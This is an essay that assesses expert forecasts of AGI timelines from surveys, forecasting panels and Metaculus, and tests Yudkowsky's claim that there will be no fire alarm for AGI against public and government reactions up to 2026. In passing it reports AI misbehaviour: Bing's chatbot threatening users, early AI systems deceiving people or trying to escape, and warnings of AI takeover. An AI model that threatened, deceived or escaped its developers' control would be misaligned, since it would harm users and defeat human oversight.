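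Since 2016 Katja Grace has led surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. One group of respondents estimates when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, assuming that science continues without major disruption. It is defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group, chosen at random, estimates when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

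| Survey | Researchers who answered | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, the analysts fit a curve to each researcher's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. People often call that year a median, although it is not the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

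The low response rates are probably not a serious problem. Grace writes in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitations did not mention risk and that 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected machine intelligence sooner, so a higher response rate might have produced a slightly earlier date.

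Other surveys from before ChatGPT gave similar answers. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), the median forecast was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, gives 2060 for machines that can do all or almost all tasks people can.

An earlier survey looks more optimistic, mostly because of who answered it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of 2040 to 2050, based on answers from 2012 and 2013. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. The survey also set a lower bar, since machines only had to do most professions as well as a typical person.

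### Forty-five years or 122

In 2016, researchers who were asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a 50% chance within 45 years, while those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Yudkowsky's essay cites 44 and 121 years, from an earlier version of the paper. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also outperform them at every occupation. Yudkowsky concluded that the respondents could not really estimate the date and were saying what sounded acceptable.

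Readers who commented on his essay had another explanation for the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated when machines would take over the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then a job they chose themselves as one that would be taken over especially late. To be consistent, they had to give a still later date for "all occupations". The reader who suggested this agreed that the gap was strong evidence that respondents had not thought about the question for even five minutes.

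The answers about single jobs support the commenters. Grace and colleagues report that among researchers educated in North America, the median wait was about 11 years for truck drivers, 41 for surgeons and 124 for AI researchers. Among those educated in Europe, it was 80 years for AI researchers. Respondents therefore gave forecasts far beyond 45 years before anyone asked them about all occupations. But AI research also consists of tasks, so their answers about it are just as hard to reconcile with the 45 years for every task.

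In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) again found a gap of about seventy years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, this time in a 2023 survey, and suggested more explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would not suffer a major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work or, despite the instructions, may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

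None of this explains another framing effect. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of success within certain numbers of years. Both formats measure the same curve, but in 2023 people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away.

Yudkowsky is therefore largely right about the distant dates, since respondents with a firm expectation would not have changed their answers by decades because of the wording. But saying they had no model of progress goes too far, because Asterisk found that their 2016 forecasts of nearer milestones were about right overall. They seem to have known something about the next decade but very little about when machines would be able to do everything.

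### How fast the date moved

A forecast can still be useful as a warning if its date is unreliable, provided that it moves closer when the event does. One way to measure this is the number of years by which the date moves earlier for each year that passes:

s = (old date − new date) / (years between the surveys)

If s is 0, the date stays put and the wait gets a year shorter every year. If s is −1, the wait never gets shorter, which is what happens when a forecaster thinks the hazard rate is constant. If s is above 0, the date is approaching faster than the calendar. The surveys give these values:

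| Question | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 (14 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 0.2 | 11 |
| Every occupation | −4 | 41 |

For six years, researchers' forecast date for AI that could do every task hardly changed. In that time, OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3, and DeepMind's programs mastered Go without learning from human games. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

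The jump was probably a real change of opinion. Even the framing that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined forecast of 2022. The new survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the two original ones gave answers very similar to everyone else's. However, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Faster progress shortens a long wait by more years than a short one, which explains some of the difference. The researchers may also have been reacting to a general sense that AI had taken off, as the public was.

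The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, so it is hard to learn much from it. Asking the same people twice does not remove the noise either. Among people who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

One of the researchers' forecasts can now be compared with what happened. In October 2023 they expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in 27 years, or around 2050. In the December 2024 survey that Todd describes, the median was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after that survey. If the two surveys are comparable, the researchers' forecast became less accurate between them.

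A panel of specialists did better in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Readers of those forecasts would have learned that AI might solve one fairly soon and that the experts strongly disagreed. The review adds that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, so it is hard to tell which experts to believe.

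Recent accuracy doesn't show whose timelines are right either, since people with short and long timelines did about equally well in the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI scored. The two groups can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much an AI with those scores could do in the world.

### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

The same panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave its views on AGI in April and May 2026. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The question was about a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

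Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. They did not say when the system itself would exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median chance of 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

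People are likely to quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI has an even chance of arriving, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. Multiplying the figures gives a rough correction:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The panellists forecast a 50% chance that most of their colleagues will agree by the late 2050s that AGI exists. Some panellists may expect AGI to exist for years before most of their colleagues admit it. The forecast is also not comparable with the 2047 date from the 2023 survey, which had a different sample and included physical work.

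The institute made a similar mistake about its own questions. Its report gave a 23% probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel.

The panel's opinion has moved only a little since the summer of 2025. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where electricity is an 8, the rating from experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Superforecasters' rating moved about twice as far.

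Forecasters on Metaculus have given earlier dates. The site's best-known AGI question describes a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a model car, and do well on exams and programming problems. The median forecast moved from the 2050s in early 2022 to the early 2030s in 2025. Meeting these criteria is easier than doing nearly every office job better than most professionals, so the different definitions explain part of the roughly twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the panel.

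The heads of AI companies expect AGI sooner than either group. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".

### Fifteen years, then ten

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a flood of alarming results leads sober researchers to concede that AGI may be fifteen years away. They concede ten years only when the signs are blatant. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median forecast was a wait of 24 years, even leaving aside the chance that it would take until after 2100. AI had already won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and was doing software tasks that take a skilled person hours. The panellists answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, and those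 results may have changed some of their minds. Still, the panel's forecast and its disagreement with the companies both fit Yudkowsky's expectation that most experts would be slow to name a near date.

Contrary to the essay, some serious people predicted near dates for human-level AI long before the signs were blatant. In 2009, when AI could do very little, Legg predicted it would arrive in sixteen to nineteen years. In the 2023 survey, researchers moved their forecast thirteen years closer than it had been little more than a year earlier. They did so before any AGI existed, but only after the public had seen ChatGPT too. The results came out in January 2024, so someone who had tried ChatGPT in December 2022 would have waited more than a year to learn from the survey that the experts were also surprised.

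How useful the change was as a warning depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2035, governments will have had about eleven years' notice from the 2023 survey that experts' timelines were shrinking. If it arrives in 2028, they will have had about four. If it arrives in 2060, the researchers' 2016 and 2022 forecasts were right, and the 2023 change was a false alarm.

In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 45 years, and a 10% chance that they would do so within nine. People willing to act on a small probability therefore did not have to wait for the 50% date to move. Fermi had called a 10% chance remote, and Rabi had disagreed. In the same survey, 48% of researchers wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. By 2023 the share who wanted more had risen to 70%.

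## Public and official reaction to AI, 2022 to 2026

Yudkowsky's second conclusion, that no signal will make it socially acceptable to act on AGI, is more about the public and governments than about forecasters. Its first serious test began with ChatGPT. A little over a year earlier, in *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) had agreed with about half of his essay but doubted that people were waiting for a fire alarm or needed one. She thought people usually escape danger because evidence mounts, discussion grows and a few brave people speak up early, at the risk of looking silly.

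### People who ignore fire alarms

Grace begins with real fires. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment, with an alarm added, in which a person alone jumps up to investigate but one sitting with calm actors stays put. In another film, people hear an alarm and wait for instructions, though many are getting nervous. They move quickly once a person in a fire warden's vest tells them to go. She also cites the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could see the smoke and hear the alarm.

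This evidence is mostly anecdotal. The psychologist who ran the filmed experiment never wrote it up, and Grace is unsure how strong the evidence is for the story about the diners. Kinateder and Warren's experiment, in which few people left if their companion ignored the alarm, is better evidence for her view.

She also sees a logical problem with Yudkowsky's account. Anyone who has seen people ignore an alarm can't be certain that leaving will look sensible this time, so an alarm that sometimes fails to create common knowledge will have trouble ever creating it.

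Grace thinks fire alarms work mainly in other ways. They wake people who are asleep, alert people in other rooms, and make a noise that nobody wants to sit through. In schools and dormitories, the authorities expect everyone to leave, and staying would mean an argument with the fire brigade. Someone wrote that rule calmly, long before any fire, and so didn't look frightened for writing it. An alarm also lets cautious people cite something besides the smell of smoke.

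Most of these mechanisms can work a little at a time, and Grace thought AI already had some of them in 2021. A worried person could cite her survey, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. She also thought a public warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because somebody else had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

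She is not sure that people stay in their seats because they are ashamed of fear. She expects that getting up alone would feel much the same if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. Perhaps walking out looks like a bid for everyone to follow, and people dread being ignored. If so, saying "I'm going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious" should make leaving easier, whereas it should make leaving harder if they are ashamed of fear. An experimenter could test this fairly easily.

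### Ozone, recombinant DNA and a reply

Grace's second argument is that societies have often acted on a risk without any single alarm. One main example is the ozone layer. Smaller groups were already worried and investigating before the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported the theory that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the layer. Several countries then banned some uses of CFCs. Her other main example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, and concern grew until the field met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, which some scientists opposed to the end.

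The ozone case supports her only in part. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. But governments did not agree on binding international cuts until 1987. Gradual concern was enough for the early national bans, but the worldwide treaty may have needed something closer to an alarm. Recombinant DNA is a better example, because scientists paused some experiments in 1974 before anybody had been hurt. It was also an easier problem, since the field was small and hardly anyone was making money from it then.

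One reader replied that alarms could be rare and that their rarity could be the problem. The reader argued that building a mechanism for creating common knowledge takes resources, and that there is little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster without one. The reader cited Covid-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and global warming as counterexamples.

The reply is right that the rarity of alarms does not refute Yudkowsky and may even support him. Grace's argument depends on the gradual process working without alarms, and these disasters show that it often fails. She partly concedes this, writing that the process does not look obviously up to the challenge and that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late.

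Yudkowsky and Grace still disagree about what a person who currently sees little danger should do. Yudkowsky thinks such a person will feel equally unsure however close AGI gets, and so should not wait for a sign. Grace advises them to keep watching the evidence and to correct for the social pressure to seem relaxed, but not to start working on AI safety merely because no warning will ever come.

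### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists some features of an event that might alert society to the danger: it should come early enough to react to, make a strong impression, and be sudden and unexpected. ChatGPT's release had all of these features, although ChatGPT had not hurt anyone.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Nearly 3,000 people had signed it when the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) wrote *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote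 in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A Fox News correspondent then asked the White House press secretary about his warning that everyone on Earth would die. She answered that the government had a "comprehensive process in place" for AI risks.

Speaking up could still be embarrassing. That week Chris Murphy, a US senator, tweeted that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry and that "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Mitchell replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect, and her reply got more likes than any of her previous tweets. Murphy complained that people were ridiculing politicians to keep them from regulating AI. Mitchell was right about the chemistry, since nobody had built ChatGPT to decide anything and its training data contained plenty of chemistry. She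 also favours regulation. But other politicians watching the exchange could have concluded that saying nothing was safer.

Mitchell did not sign the letter. It claimed that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and she objected that this claim relied on a paper by Microsoft researchers whose experiments outsiders could not repeat. She also feared adding to the hype. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI that year, gave different reasons for not signing in *AI safety*. He noted that the organisers had not consulted the companies that would have to pause. He also thought the letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was poorly defined and would mostly hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up.

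Aaronson describes two groups that both wanted to slow AI down but were barely on speaking terms. One worried about bias, misinformation and the power of technology companies, and the other about superintelligent AI killing everyone. Several prominent members of the first group refused to sign because they thought it would lend respectability to science fiction. Unlike the people in the smoke-filled room, both groups were openly alarmed, but they disagreed about what the danger was.

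On 1 May 2023 the public learned that Geoffrey Hinton, probably the most famous living AI researcher, had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, seeing one person walk out made others much more likely to leave, and Hinton did something similar by leaving Google.

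Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #14* called it "One very good sentence" and noted that the warning came from within the AI industry.

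This statement is the closest thing so far to a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. After it, people who worried about extinction no longer had to worry alone or explain why the experts disagreed with them. It worked through the authority of the people who signed it, as Grace would have expected. But unlike a real fire alarm, which tells everyone to leave the building, it proposed no policy. It also gave no date, and these omissions are probably one reason so many people could sign it.

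### Alarms with a response attached

Aaronson's own proposal was to decide on the alarms in advance, along with what to do when each one rings. He had already had two in mind, the first use of chatbots for cheating at school or university and the first suicide of a depressed person after talking to one, and both had happened. He suggested several more, including these:

- a hacker uses a chatbot to find security flaws and then exploits them
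- a government's intelligence service uses one to mass-produce propaganda
- a child dies because the parents followed a chatbot's medical advice
- a terrorist uses one to help make weapons for an attack

He saw further uses for such a list. If people agree that some behaviour is unacceptable, forecasters can try to predict which model will first be capable of it. If the trend from earlier models suggests that the next model will have that capability, there is a clear case for delaying its release. Testers also know what to look for.

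At least two of these warning signs have since appeared. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that groups linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its models for covert propaganda. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to find and exploit weaknesses in organisations' systems. The companies closed the accounts but went on releasing stronger models, and governments had not agreed beforehand on what should happen in such cases.

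Aaronson's examples are also weak warnings of AGI, because people can cause these harms with fairly ordinary chatbots. They would show that AI was being misused, not that it was about to match human intelligence. Grace's 2021 version of the idea was broader. She recommended choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone had a reason to argue about the results, getting respected authorities to agree on what each result would mean, and publicising how far away each result was. She also suggested, not very seriously, that alarms should sound in every building when OpenAI reached GPT-7, until the responsible authorities had checked that it was safe.

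AI companies have built some alarms of this kind for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. In May 2025 it applied the next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic didn't need the public to agree that it was time to act, but it had chosen the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself, and it could rewrite the policy.

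Several American states now require large developers to publish such policies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) sets out the main rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, will be the first to require yearly independent audits, from 2028.

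California passed a law whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, a possibility that Yudkowsky's critics in 2017 would probably have considered science fiction. Experts were still arguing about whether a model could escape when the law passed, which supports Grace's view that governments can act on a disputed risk. But the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and does not limit how capable a model may be.

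### Worry without a date

By autumn 2026, worry about AI was common in the United States. In AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

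These results make it hard to believe that people are still hiding their worry about AI. Worried people can see from published polls that others are worried too. Majorities in both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, so worry about AI had not yet become a sign of belonging to one political side, as Grace thinks worry about climate change has.

The polls are weaker evidence about AGI. People who think AI is developing too fast may be thinking of their jobs or their electricity bills. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer when a pollster has just mentioned human survival, and it doesn't show how much a person would give up to reduce the risk. Other countries may not react the same way either. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

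Experts disagree about when the danger will come. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Forbes Australia reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano's warning is especially striking because he had long expected AI to develop more gradually than Yudkowsky did. But six months earlier, the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought it would take at least two more decades for most of the panel to agree that AGI existed.

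People who expect AGI soon and people who don't can both cite good evidence from November 2026. That month, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Those who expect AGI soon can argue that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis will learn to write a decent research report before long. Skeptics can reply that mathematics was the easy part because a computer can check a proof and find the model's errors, which is the reply Yudkowsky expected in 2017 after every success.

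Incidents of AI misbehaving are just as open to dispute. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several of its users. The essayist Gwern argues that people's reactions show why there will be no warning shots, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people can see a warning shot in an incident that others consider a minor bug the company can easily patch. In August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

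Politicians have gone further than a reader of the 2017 essay would expect, though mostly in proposals. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason magazine, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, objects that the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits would cover existing systems. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, which would have been hard to imagine from a member of Congress nine years earlier.

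### How the essay's predictions have fared

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* was most clearly wrong in predicting that prestigious heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against the fear of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead signed a statement endorsing that fear. In 2015, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so the prediction already described OpenAI poorly when it was published.

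Yudkowsky predicted that people in charge would typically dismiss the danger from AI, but by 2023 those who did were the exception. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told the BBC that June that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". The complaint that worrying about extinction distracts from respectable problems such as bias was still common, but it came mainly from academics and critics of AI companies.

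The actions of the laboratory heads fit Yudkowsky's pessimism better. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The laboratory heads acknowledged the danger, which Yudkowsky had expected them to mock, but all three companies kept building larger models.

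He also predicted that eminent scientists would not believe AGI was near until it had arrived. Hinton is a counterexample, whether or not he was right to change his mind, because talking to chatbots and thinking about how they learn helped persuade him in 2023.

The prediction that the dispute would continue has held up well, although sceptics have had to change their arguments. Yudkowsky imagined them arguing, shortly before AGI, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both. No sign has won general acceptance as proof that AGI is two, five or ten years away. ChatGPT came closest, persuading many people that AI was advancing quickly, but they disagreed widely about how far away AGI was.

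The essay was less accurate about public fear. Yudkowsky wrote that any general panic would be a coincidence, set off by a Hollywood film and focused on relatively trivial dangers. Public concern has risen since 2022 without becoming a panic, but a real advance in AI set it off, and many people say they are worried about human survival. The part about films was partly right. The Associated Press reported that President Biden watched a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. An aide said that if Biden had not already been concerned, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

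Governments' record since then is mixed. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, his vice-president said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That reversal fits Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, which holds that institutions that ignore an obvious danger will also mishandle the next warning. The state laws on AI fit it less well, since legislators passed them after the federal government had lost interest.

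### What Yudkowsky has said since

In an interview the week his Time article appeared, Yudkowsky said he might have been wrong to assume that the idea of stopping AI had no popular support. Friends had told him that people outside the technology industry were quite open to it, and he thought it would be foolish not to even try. He was less hopeful about governments, and said he would be shocked if the US government put $100 billion into making AI safe once GPT-5 was out. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no such programme followed.

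His institute, MIRI, also changed course. It announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now public communication and policy instead of technical research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI. MIRI would have had little reason to make that change if it still thought society could not respond before AGI.

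Yudkowsky does not seem to have withdrawn the essay's main claim, but he now states it less strongly. In 2017 he wrote that there would be no fire alarm, "Period." On the website for his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *The Lemoine Effect* says there may be no single tripwire that makes the world take the issue seriously. It adds that the world could still wake up in many ways, which is close to what Grace argued in 2021. The page also gives a new reason for doubt, which is that the first AI systems to deceive people or try to escape did so clumsily and harmlessly, and researchers got used to it. A companion page, *Will there be warning shots?*, lists some of these cases and argues that clearer ones would help much more if people prepared for them now.

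Yudkowsky's best argument about action comes from the 2023 interview. He thinks the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because both understood which steps would lead to it. He compares AI to a nuclear weapon that produces more gold the larger it gets, until it reaches a size nobody can calculate and ignites the atmosphere. People could be very frightened of such a weapon and still build a slightly bigger one, because the last one had only made them richer. A fire alarm that made fear respectable would not solve that problem, because people would also have to agree on where to stop.

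## What the cases share, where they differ and what can be inferred

The main forecasts about flight, nuclear energy, Go and AI compare with events like this:

| Forecast | What happened | Error | Change of mind | Who could see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, August 1901: no flight for fifty years | Flight after 28 months | Far too late | Within 14 months | The brothers, Chanute and a few friends |
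| Szilard, December 1938: the chain reaction will not work | Reactor after less than four years | Wrong | After five weeks | At first, two chemists in Berlin |
| Fermi, January 1939: 10% chance of neutrons from fission, or of enough for a chain reaction | Neutrons after about five weeks, reactor after nearly four years | Perhaps too low | After about five weeks, on the neutrons | Physicists everywhere until 1940, then mostly those on the project |
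| MAUD Committee, July 1941: material for a bomb by the end of 1943 | Summer of 1945 | A year and a half too early | – | A few dozen scientists and officials |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer chess champion within ten years | Forty years | Thirty years too early | – | Anyone who followed computer chess |
| Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years until a computer wins at Go | Less than nineteen years | More than eighty years too late | – | Anyone who followed published games |
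| Hsu, 2007: ten years for Go | Eight and a half years | About right | – | Anyone who followed published games |
| Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years for Go | Two years | Eight years too late | – | At the end, only DeepMind |
| Hypermind forecasters, August 2021: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Far too low | – | Google, until it published the result |
| AI researchers, December 2024: a Millennium problem by about 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late | – | Mainly the leading laboratories |
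| AI researchers, 2016: machines better at every task by 2061 | Not yet | Unknown | Moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey | Partly public, partly inside the laboratories |

A dash means there is no record here of the forecasters changing their minds before the event.

Most of these forecasts placed the breakthrough too late, but that is weak evidence of a general pattern, because histories of technology rarely mention people who confidently expected something that never came.

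Wright, Szilard and Fermi all gave up their doubts because of experiments. Chanute's encouragement had not convinced Wright, and Rabi and Szilard's arguments had not convinced Fermi.

In three cases the breakthrough came about fourteen months after an important test: the glider season of 1902 for the Wrights, the k of 0.87 for Fermi's group, and gold at the Mathematical Olympiad for AI's first Millennium problem. This is probably a coincidence, because the tests are chosen in hindsight. Fermi's interval would be three years and nine months if counted from the first detection of neutrons at Columbia.

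Forecasts were much better when the forecaster knew what work remained. In September 1903, Wilbur's forecast of his first trial was off by only seven weeks. The MAUD Committee was nearly right about how long a bomb would take once serious work began, and Groves was right to within days. The worst errors came from people who were waiting for a discovery or a method that nobody had yet. But Simon and Newell mistakenly thought they knew what remained to be done in chess, and their forecast was off by thirty years.

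The cases differ most in what outsiders could learn. The Wrights shared their best results only with friends. The physicists published theirs for over a year and then stopped. Go programs played in public, so anyone could track their progress until the last months, when DeepMind worked in private. An insider's confidence may therefore give the world years of warning or none, depending on whether others can see the evidence behind it.

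### How much a doubtful remark should count

Suppose that experts say "fifty years" in 50% of cases when success is two years away, and in 80% of cases when it really is fifty years away. (These figures are made up.) The remark then favours the distant date by

0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 to 1

A listener who thought the two dates equally likely should raise the probability of the distant one only slightly, from 50% to 1.6/2.6, or about 62%, even though the remark sounds so definite.

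An expert gives the listener more information by not saying "fifty years" than by saying it. Experts don't say it in 50% of cases when success is near and 20% when it is far off, which favours the near date by 2.5 to 1. A listener who started at even odds should then put the near date at about 71%. With these figures, people who want a warning should pay more attention to experts who stop sounding doubtful than to those who still sound doubtful.

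The stories about pioneers bear only on the 50%. Strictly, only Wright's does, because Fermi gave no date and nobody has traced the fifty years that Yudkowsky attributes to him. The result depends heavily on that figure:

| Experts who say "fifty years" when success is two years away | Odds for the distant date | Probability of the distant date, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
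| 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 80% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Yudkowsky's claim that doubt feels the same at any distance from a breakthrough corresponds to the last row. But the stories of pessimistic pioneers would exist in the first row too, because one doubtful expert in ten is enough to supply an essay with examples.

Even a random sample of two experts would barely narrow down the share who would say "fifty years". If that share were 22%, both would say it about one time in twenty. Yudkowsky's examples were not a random sample, so they support an even weaker conclusion.

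A panel of experts may be little more informative than one expert, because experts in one field read the same papers and talk to each other. If ten experts made up their minds independently and all said "fifty years", the odds for the distant date would be 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. But if they all doubt for the same reason, the other nine add almost nothing to the first. The agreement of the famous researchers who nodded along at Yudkowsky's conference may have been little stronger as evidence than the opinion of one of them.

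In a fair test, researchers would list technologies before looking for quotable remarks, and would include some that people expected but never got. For each technology, they would record what the leading specialists thought at fixed intervals, such as two, ten and fifty years before success, including specialists who said nothing memorable. The forecasts would need dates, probabilities and clear definitions. With a hundred independent cases at each distance, the margins of error on the 50% and 80% would be about ten and eight percentage points, small enough to tell the two figures apart.

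### The record of long-range forecasts

Nobody seems to have run that test, but several people have scored large collections of old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for good evidence and was disappointed. He complains that people argue for or against long-range forecasting by listing a few predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly.

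Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and often nobody planned to check whether they had been right.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) looked at predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts were about as accurate as everyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. If doubters were usually the ones who got technology wrong, as the stories of Wright and Fermi suggest, predictions of no change should have been less accurate.

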